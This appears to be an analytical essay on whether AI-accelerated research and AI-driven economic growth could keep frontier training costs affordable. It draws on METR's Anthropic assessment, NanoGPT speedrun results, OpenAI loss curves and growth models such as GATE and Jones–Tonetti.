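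Full automation could save far more, even if r is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which efficiency doubles in the first month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still doubles five times in about 300 days. A model that cost $400 million to train would then cost $12.5 million. If progress continued on this path, total efficiency gains would for about two and a half years stay ahead of the tenfold a year needed to keep costs flat. After that, costs would be higher than at the start and rising.

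If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last. Ten doublings would cut costs a thousandfold in about 80 days. The $400 million model would then cost $400,000, and training would reach the budget limit 5.5 to 7.9 years later if costs grew at past rates. These savings could not continue forever, because r must fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware.

Automated research would cut costs more slowly because new models take time to train. Automated researchers cannot benefit from a better training method until developers have trained a model with it, and frontier runs take months. Forethought suggests that developers would use some of each efficiency gain to shorten their runs. With a 30-fold gain, they could finish training in a third of the time and still increase effective compute tenfold. They might also improve existing models without retraining them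 from scratch.

Developers would not necessarily spend less in any of these scenarios. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour makes an additional dollar of research compute 2.1 times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also counts the compute that runs the AI researchers as a separate input, so replacing people with AI moves part of the research budget from salaries to chips. A company with fixed compute would get more from its chips, but it would also have a stronger reason to buy more.

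## What AI has saved in training so far

AI's direct savings in training have been small so far. The best-documented direct saving at a frontier developer is a cut of about 1% in the training time of Google's Gemini models. AI may have saved far more by speeding up research, and there is good evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic. The dollar value of the speed-up is harder to estimate, because Anthropic used it to build better models rather than cheaper ones and has kept most of the relevant data secret.

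### Faster code and better chips

In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic test scores each version. The best versions become the starting point for further changes. One program it improved was a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is code that performs one kind of calculation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The kernel has to divide the matrices into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a rule for doing so that made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

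The 1% saving is much smaller than the 23% speedup because the kernel takes up only a small part of the training run. A kernel that is 23% faster finishes in 1 ÷ 1.23 = 81% of the time, which saves 19%. If this shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. On a run as expensive as Grok 4's, a 1% saving is worth about $5 million, and Google saves 1% on every run that uses the kernel. But by the earlier formula for one-off savings, this delays the date when training costs reach a given budget by only three to four days.

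AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google had already used another AI system, AlphaChip, to lay out the components of several TPU generations with shorter wires between them. Researchers who tried to reproduce AlphaChip's results in 2023 found that conventional methods did at least as well, but Google replied that they had not trained the system properly. Even if a better layout gave a chip 5% more computing power at the same price, rising training costs would reach a given budget only two to three weeks later.

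### What replacing researchers could save

AI could also save money by doing the work of research staff, but it could save no more than the staff cost. In the estimates discussed earlier, staff made up between a quarter and a half of development costs. If AI did all of their work for free, development would become 1.3 to 2 times cheaper, which would postpone the budget limit by three to nine months. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the AI would need chips to run on.

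Companies are still far from this limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. If Anthropic had cut its staff costs by the same 26%, its development costs would have fallen by 7% to 13%. But the company has kept hiring, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher called hiring probably the biggest factor in the company's faster progress.

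### The NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, directly shows AI's contribution to training efficiency. Contestants race to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Because the target and the hardware stay the same, each new record also lowers the cost of training to that loss.

METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $2 per chip-hour, the price of a run fell from $12 to $0.38. Most of the gain came from existing methods. Techniques that contributors copied from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of earlier work made it a further 3.0 times faster, and inventions a further 1.6 times.

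The official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records, each shared with a human. The agents' changes included improving how the code used memory and adjusting the training schedule. One agent, Station, discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but they were not clearly worse than recent human records. The history omits failed attempts and does not show how much the humans guided the agents.

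METR (July 2026) compared agents and people by cost. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six AI models work on the code from record 78 onwards and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would have achieved the same improvement and above which people are the better investment.

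The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the code. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did find improvements. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and probably used them wastefully. Cheaper AI labour would therefore have saved little in this test.

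Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes larger tests on a related contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or by 2%. They used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost $28,000 to $56,000 at $2 to $4 an hour, although the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle. Each 1% reduction therefore took $14,000 to $28,000 of computing, several times METR's estimate for human labour. The comparison is unfair to the agents, because the human estimate leaves out the cost of experiments and comes from a different version of the contest.

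Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The models started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the best human recipe took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got it down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days on eight chips, closing 82% of the gap to the human result. That run used about 1,700 chip-hours, worth $3,300 to $6,700, excluding the cost of the model itself.

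The agents found no fundamentally new method, so the test mostly measured how well they could rediscover what people already knew. The best models experimented more carefully than the others. They repeated tests with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that no longer helped. The ranking hardly changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. This modestly supports the view that better AI researchers can get more out of the same compute.

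Small contests can produce methods useful for training frontier models. Muon, a training method that a human contributor invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. No AI agent had made a comparable contribution in METR's records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI has sped up frontier research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test results for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the work.

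Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

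The true uncertainty is wider than this interval, which covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

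Some of the increase could also be a single jump. Anthropic introduced a larger type of model, Mythos, in 2026, and the public models alone are consistent with a jump at that point followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue to improve at the faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a new trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one, and it fitted the data quite well.

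METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other factors played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

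Other calculations also imply that individual researchers have sped up much more than the company as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, and perhaps 10 times by now, since the easiest improvements are gone. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him.

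### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check METR's most important conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of what might limit further progress. METR could say where a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

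Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." METR also worked only from records and interviews, without using the unreleased models.

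Anthropic had earlier been more cautious in public than internally. In the public version of a risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

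### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Karthik Tadepalli's main objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not research compute. The calculation behind Tadepalli's lower figure assumes that a company whose researchers become K times as productive also gives them K times as much compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, progress then becomes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast,

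of which AI contributes 55% on a logarithmic scale and the extra compute 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives AI 44% of the acceleration and research compute 36%, and leaves 20% for other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) sets out the calculation, along with Tadepalli's answers to possible objections.

The split assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, but a company that needs more research compute has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If extra compute gets more expensive, the company will buy less of it, and AI will account for more of the acceleration. But Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. AI's share could also be higher if Anthropic was slow to move chips to research. For the share to reach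 80%, though, Anthropic must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that depends so much on compute.

METR's interviews fit Tadepalli's account. One researcher said that the work was no longer limited by code but by ideas and compute. Others said they were trying many more experiments than before. METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months, but that could simply be because Anthropic was buying enough.

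Tadepalli's account depends on research compute having grown faster than in the past, and there is little public evidence that it did. Anthropic's total compute spending has kept growing about fourfold a year, as before. Research could have received a rising share of that total, but Anthropic has not published enough to show this. The 44% figure is therefore a calculation of what a sensible company would have done.

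The two shares may also measure different things. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, crediting AI with the whole effect is reasonable. But Anthropic still had to pay for those chips, so Tadepalli's split is the better guide to what AI saved.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that some of the acceleration could be a delayed gain from reinforcement learning. Developers greatly expanded this kind of training from late 2024 and may have needed time to learn how to use it well or apply it to larger models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration when reasoning models appeared, around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer on each task. One of its four measures, based on coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.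 Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting.

METR could consider this explanation because it had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, but the redactions prevent readers from seeing how well it fits. A delayed gain would also be hard to separate from AI's contribution, because AI agents help write the tasks and code for reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records

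OpenAI's loss data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, are a second sign of acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the change, because OpenAI measured the loss before that stage of training.

The ratio is high partly because earlier progress was slow. At 0.022 a year, the loss fell by only about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026. If the faster rate of 0.156 a year has lasted eight months, it has lowered the loss by about another 0.10. In that case, the loss fell by about 0.045 a year over the whole period, twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

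The average is the better figure if OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, as gw believes. The faster decline began around the time of Spud, a March 2026 model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months later, which would be enough time for an even larger training run, since outside estimates put the longest runs at three to four months. On this account, human research and more chips could explain most of the fall.

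The graph by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham does not rule out a contribution from AI, because coding agents also improved greatly around that time. But the timing alone is not enough to separate AI's contribution from other causes. According to Lorica, Pachocki, who published the data, expects AI to help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, so the largest effects may be yet to come.

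Measurement problems could account for some of the change. OpenAI switched to a new way of splitting text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the later decline look more sudden. It would not explain the rapid fall during 2026, when the loss was already far below its earlier level. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. The test also covers only code, so training on more code could lower the loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

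General capability scores have not sped up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, offered on December 5, that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a difficult benchmark task can require thousands of tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models got much better at such tasks in 2024 and 2025 with almost no change in loss, so a smooth rise in capability could come from progress in reasoning at first and progress in pretraining later.

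Anthropic released its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. It also falls over time, which makes it less likely that the decline is specific to OpenAI's test. But loss figures from different companies are not comparable, so the curves cannot show which company trains more efficiently. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. For example, developers could respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

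### From faster progress to dollars

Faster progress saves money only if the same result would otherwise have cost more. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and reaches a loss of 1.00. Its next model, trained with a new method, uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reaches 0.90. At about $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly the estimated price for Grok 4, the first model costs $100 million and the second $300 million. If the old method would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or $900 million, to reach 0.90, the new method has saved $600 million even though the company spent more than before. If finding the method took an extra $200 million of experiments and AI use, the net saving on the first run to use it is $400 million.

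METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of what AI might save, under two assumptions. The first is that Anthropic's training compute and efficiency grew at the industry-wide rates given earlier, fivefold and threefold a year, so its effective compute grew 15-fold a year. The second is that scores on the capability index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, effective compute grows by 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so all of the acceleration must come from efficiency.

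The table includes only AI's share of that extra efficiency. The last column shows how fast training costs would grow if the company went back to the old pace of progress and chips improved by 49% a year.

| Acceleration | AI's share | Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth factor of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 3.4 |
| 1.4 times | 44% | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times | 44% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
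| 1.9 times | 80% | 21 | 0.5 |

The cost of keeping up the old pace would halve every year in the most favourable case and double in the least favourable. With an acceleration of only 1.1, the lowest of METR's estimates, costs would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.0 a year, almost as fast as before. The higher estimates of acceleration probably overstate the saving, because benchmark scores also rise when developers spend more on reinforcement learning or let models compute for longer. The gains could also shrink as the easier improvements run out.

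So far, AI has lowered the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but no frontier developer has chosen to spend less. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense almost quadrupled while its research was speeding up, and OpenAI did its largest training run while its loss was falling fastest.

To measure the saving, a developer would have to publish each model's training compute and its loss, measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. It would also have to retrain small models with its old methods to find out how much compute those methods would have needed. For reinforcement learning, it would need scores on a fixed set of tasks and the compute used in each stage of training. To subtract the cost of research, it would need figures for experiments and for its own use of AI. Anthropic has proposed that companies report how they divide their compute, which would supply part of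 this information.

These data would show the savings from better methods, but not how much of those savings came from AI. The clearest test would be to give AI to some research teams and not others, though METR warns that such experiments are very difficult to do accurately. They would also require a company to slow down some of its researchers.

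## Whether AI could raise output enough to pay for more scaling

Even if AI made the economy grow by 30% a year, ten times the usual rate, training costs would still grow faster than the economy at their current pace. If the cost of a training run starts at $1.5 billion and rises 2.4-fold each year, it would reach 1% of US output in about six years with no economic growth, and in just under nine with 30% annual growth. However, AI companies can also increase their revenue without economic growth, by winning more of the money that people and businesses already spend.

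### Capturing existing spending

Employers worldwide pay their workers about $50 trillion a year, as Potlogea and Ho (2025) note in *AI and explosive growth redux*. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of roughly $105 billion in the summer of 2026, or 0.2% of that. If this revenue doubled every year, it would reach $5 trillion, a tenth of today's pay, in less than six years, even if the economy did not grow. That might just cover the research compute needed for a final run costing 1% of US output, or $320 billion. If final runs still made up a tenth of research compute, the total would be about $3.2 trillion. But revenue could not keep doubling much longer, because three more doublings would take it to 80% of today's pay.

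AI can also bring users large benefits without bringing developers much revenue. Suppose an accountant charges $100 for a task that an AI model can do with $2 of computing. A developer without competitors could charge almost $100, but if several developers offer equally good models, competition pushes the price towards $2 and the customer keeps most of the $98 saving. Similarly, computers spread through the whole economy, but information technology's share of US value added has stayed below about 5% since the 1980s because its prices fell so fast.

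Open models are one possible source of such competition. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI used open models. Business data show a similarly small share. But open models' share has grown a lot on low-cost platforms that direct requests to different models. Their customers tend to be heavy, sophisticated users, so this growth could be an early sign of a wider shift.

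Only part of any economic gain from AI would go to training. Suppose AI raises US output by 10%, or $3.2 trillion a year, and developers capture a tenth of that as revenue. If they spend 40% of this $320 billion on research compute, the share of revenue Anthropic appears to have spent in the first half of 2026, and a tenth of that spending goes to final training runs, those runs would receive about $13 billion a year. If a run costs $1.5 billion today and the cost rises 2.4-fold a year, a single run would cost more than that in two and a half years, even if one developer received all the money. A government could use taxes to direct more of the gain to training, but it would have to choose training over other uses of the money.

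### How growth moves the ceiling

If output multiplies by h each year, a budget set as a share of output does too. The cost C, growing by a factor of g, then meets the budget B when C × gᵗ = B × hᵗ, which gives

t = ln(B/C) ÷ ln(g/h).

This is the earlier formula, except that the growth factor of cost (g) is divided by the growth factor of output (h). For a $1.5 billion run, a ceiling of $320 billion and output growth of 30% a year, g/h is 2.4 ÷ 1.3 = 1.85, and the cost reaches the ceiling in 8.7 years. The table shows how many years the cost of the same run takes to reach 1% of US output at other growth rates.

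| Yearly growth factor of cost | No output growth | 3% a year | 30% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 | 14 | 37 | Never |
| 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 29 |
| 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

Output growth of 30% a year cannot sustain training costs that rise 2.4-fold a year. The training run's share of output would still multiply by 1.85 each year, rising from 1% to 100% in seven and a half years. Output would have to grow by 140% a year to keep the share constant.

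Fast economic growth would still pay for more scaling than slow growth. If training spending stays at a fixed share of output and chip price-performance rises by 49% a year, training compute can grow 1.5-fold a year in an economy growing at 3%, and 1.9-fold in one growing at 30%. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. Matching that rate with 30% economic growth would require chip price-performance to rise almost fourfold a year. AI might speed up chip design, but that would be a second breakthrough, in addition to the one that raised economic growth.

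### How automation could produce 30% growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years (Davidson, 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years.

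Growth accelerated over much of the past 10,000 years because higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, higher output has led to more machines but not more workers. AI could restore the loop because a company that wants more AI workers can buy more chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be. They assume that an AI worker can replace an average human one, that labour accounts for 70% of production and that technology does not otherwise improve. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

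cost of an AI worker ≤ (savings rate)^(10/7) × $150,000,

where the savings rate is the share of output that the economy invests. To estimate the cost, they take a best guess for the computing done by a human brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, and divide it by the amount of computing that a dollar of hardware provided in 2023. The result is about $15,000 per worker, so the economy would have to invest at least 20% of its output. Western countries have often done that.

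The result depends heavily on the cost per worker. At $60,000 per worker, the economy would have to invest 53% of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to invest all of it. The brain estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, and a brain's worth of computing does not guarantee software as capable as a person. But chips have become much cheaper since 2023. If price-performance rose by 49% a year for three years, the $15,000 cost would fall to about $4,500. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that investment delays of a few years would lower growth only slightly.

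Invention could make growth faster still. For the US economy, past data suggest that doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. In the terms used earlier for software, r is only 0.32, which would be far too low for growth to accelerate if only research grew. But if machines can do all the work, and twice as many machines produce twice as much, doubling investment eventually multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The economy can then more than double its investment again, so growth speeds up. Even if doubling the machines raised output only 1.7-fold, the two effects together would still slightly more than double output.

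There are early signs that AI can speed up invention. Carollo and colleagues point to OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously open question in mathematics, and to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Both examples provide little evidence about how quickly discoveries become products.

Growth could also be explosive for a limited time while AI takes over existing work. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33% a year and could then return to normal. This would have the same effect as a one-off tenfold cut in training costs, delaying the ceiling by 2.6 years if costs rise 2.4-fold a year.

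Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They report that Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. They take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but argue that preventing explosive growth this way would require lasting worldwide coordination against strong incentives to use AI. Other obstacles include shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu find that critics rarely calculate how low a limit these would set.

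### Epoch AI's model of the whole loop

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, connects the cost of AI with the growth that might pay for it. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to benefit people most over time. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. The planner uses some of the resulting compute to train models that can do more tasks, and the rest to run those models as digital workers. Their work adds to output, and the planner can reinvest part of the increase.

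The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective training compute until AI can do them all. If automating every task takes a millionfold increase in compute, for example, each tenfold increase automates a sixth of the tasks that people did at the start. Running a model for longer can substitute for some training, within limits.

The tasks depend on one another, so people who still do essential work can hold back the whole economy. The model represents this with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61 between tasks. A simplified calculation shows what this number does. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. Labour input, human and AI combined, then rises by a factor of

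(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 350 | 100 | 10 |

The speed of automation matters as much as the elasticity, because a 2.5-fold rise is 20% a year over five years but less than 5% a year over twenty. Output would rise less than labour input until the economy had built enough factories, offices and equipment to go with it. If displaced workers did not find new jobs, automating 30% of tasks would raise labour input only 1.7-fold at GATE's elasticity.

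The full model gives results of a similar size. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI has automated between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers do not move to other jobs. With all three in place, growth at 40% automation was still 12% a year, comparable to the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century, but it became explosive only around full automation.

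Some of the predictions are clearly wrong. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, about 25 times what companies were on course to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Adding investors' uncertainty and the limits on what developers capture lowers investment to about 15% of output, which is still many times too high. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may also fear regulation and taxes, or see flaws in the model that its builders have missed.

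If automation could eventually do work for which employers pay $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by even one year could justify trillions in spending to a planner who counts everyone's benefits. A company would count only its own revenue. GATE contains no competing companies, prices, wages or interest rates, so it can show whether the world as a whole would gain from more investment, but not whether any developer could afford it.

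The model also treats software as a perfect substitute for workers in every task, although many tasks would also need robots, and it ignores limits on training data. In the other direction, it leaves out technological advances outside AI, which would raise growth. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, sees its central mechanism as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate, within limits set by how tasks depend on one another, the cost of rapid expansion and physics.

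Fast growth in GATE would not necessarily lead to ever larger training runs. Training is valuable there because it extends the range of tasks that AI can do. Once AI can do every task in the model, the planner has no reason to train further and can use all the compute to run digital workers. In reality, AI might learn to do things that no person can, which would give developers a reason to keep training.

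### Why the remaining human tasks could limit growth

The main case against explosive growth starts from the same dependence between tasks. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. When machines make some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on what is still expensive, such as work that needs a person. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Growth then depends more and more on the part of the economy that improves slowly, so it can remain modest even when machines do nearly everything. Aghion, Jones and Jones find, however, that growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research.

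History supports those who doubt that AI will bring 30% growth. Electricity, engines and computers each automated a great deal of work, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years. Anyone who predicts 30% growth has to explain why AI would be different.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT gave a much lower estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI could profitably affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, to get a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, summarise this as less than 0.1 percentage points a year. They also cite a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of the inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. The disagreement hardly matters for training budgets, because even an extra 0.7 points a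 year for six years would make the economy only about 4% larger and move the ceiling by less than three weeks.

Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but its result depends on which tasks it counts. If AI affected half of all work and cut its cost by half, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25%. AI has improved greatly since 2024, so the original list of tasks is probably too short. The estimate also leaves out new scientific discoveries, which explosive growth would depend on.

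Jones and Tonetti give the most detailed version of the objection. In their model, every task is essential, and the scarcest one limits total output. If software accounts for 2% of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software would make the economy only about 2% larger, because everything else would remain as scarce as before.

Jones and Tonetti applied the model to US data for the past 70 years. A company replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference has been at least 3 percentage points a year. If automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would have been lost. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool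 to identify which tasks companies automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

In simulations where AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth keeps accelerating but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The acceleration comes late because the last essential tasks that need people must be automated first. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

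These numbers are less firm than the argument behind them, and may change, according to the March 2026 draft. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, written earlier that month, Coey (2026) quotes estimates from the same paper that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion would be detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites 13% annual growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% by then because automation could come much sooner than Jones assumes. If output grew 13% a year, a training run whose cost rises 2.4-fold a year would reach 1% of US output in about seven years instead of six.

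Coey attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to their views on weak links. But GATE also has weak links, with an elasticity not far from 0.5, and still produces very fast growth. The two models differ more in how quickly machines take over tasks and improve at them. If a machine's productivity grows 3 percentage points a year faster than a person's, it takes 23 years to double relative to the person's. The price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell 5- to 10-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If AI improved at a similar rate across real work, and could move into many occupations at once, the historical pattern would be a poor guide.

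However, rapid improvement at automated tasks does not speed up the tasks that remain. Even if an AI system can design a power station in an hour, building it still requires a site, permits, equipment and workers. Before growth could reach 30%, AI would have to spread to physical work and to decisions that people now reserve for themselves. This may plausibly happen eventually, but there is no sign yet in the economic data that it will happen within the six to nine years that matter for training costs.

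### What the US data show so far

AI has already affected US growth, mainly through construction and equipment purchases. The government's first estimate, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), shows output growing at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported an estimate that AI could be driving about a third of growth.

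That share depends on how one treats imports. If an American company spends $100 on servers and $90 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 but US output rises by only $10. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) uses revised third-quarter data to show that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which creates more domestic work.

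The boom also takes resources from other industries. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% as data centres displaced home building. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) adds that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025, and that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. More spending on AI therefore does not mean that AI has made the economy more productive.

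Productivity is a better test, because the growth models depend on AI helping the same number of people produce more. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the preliminary figure in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the roughly 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but close to the average since the late 1940s. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the newest models.

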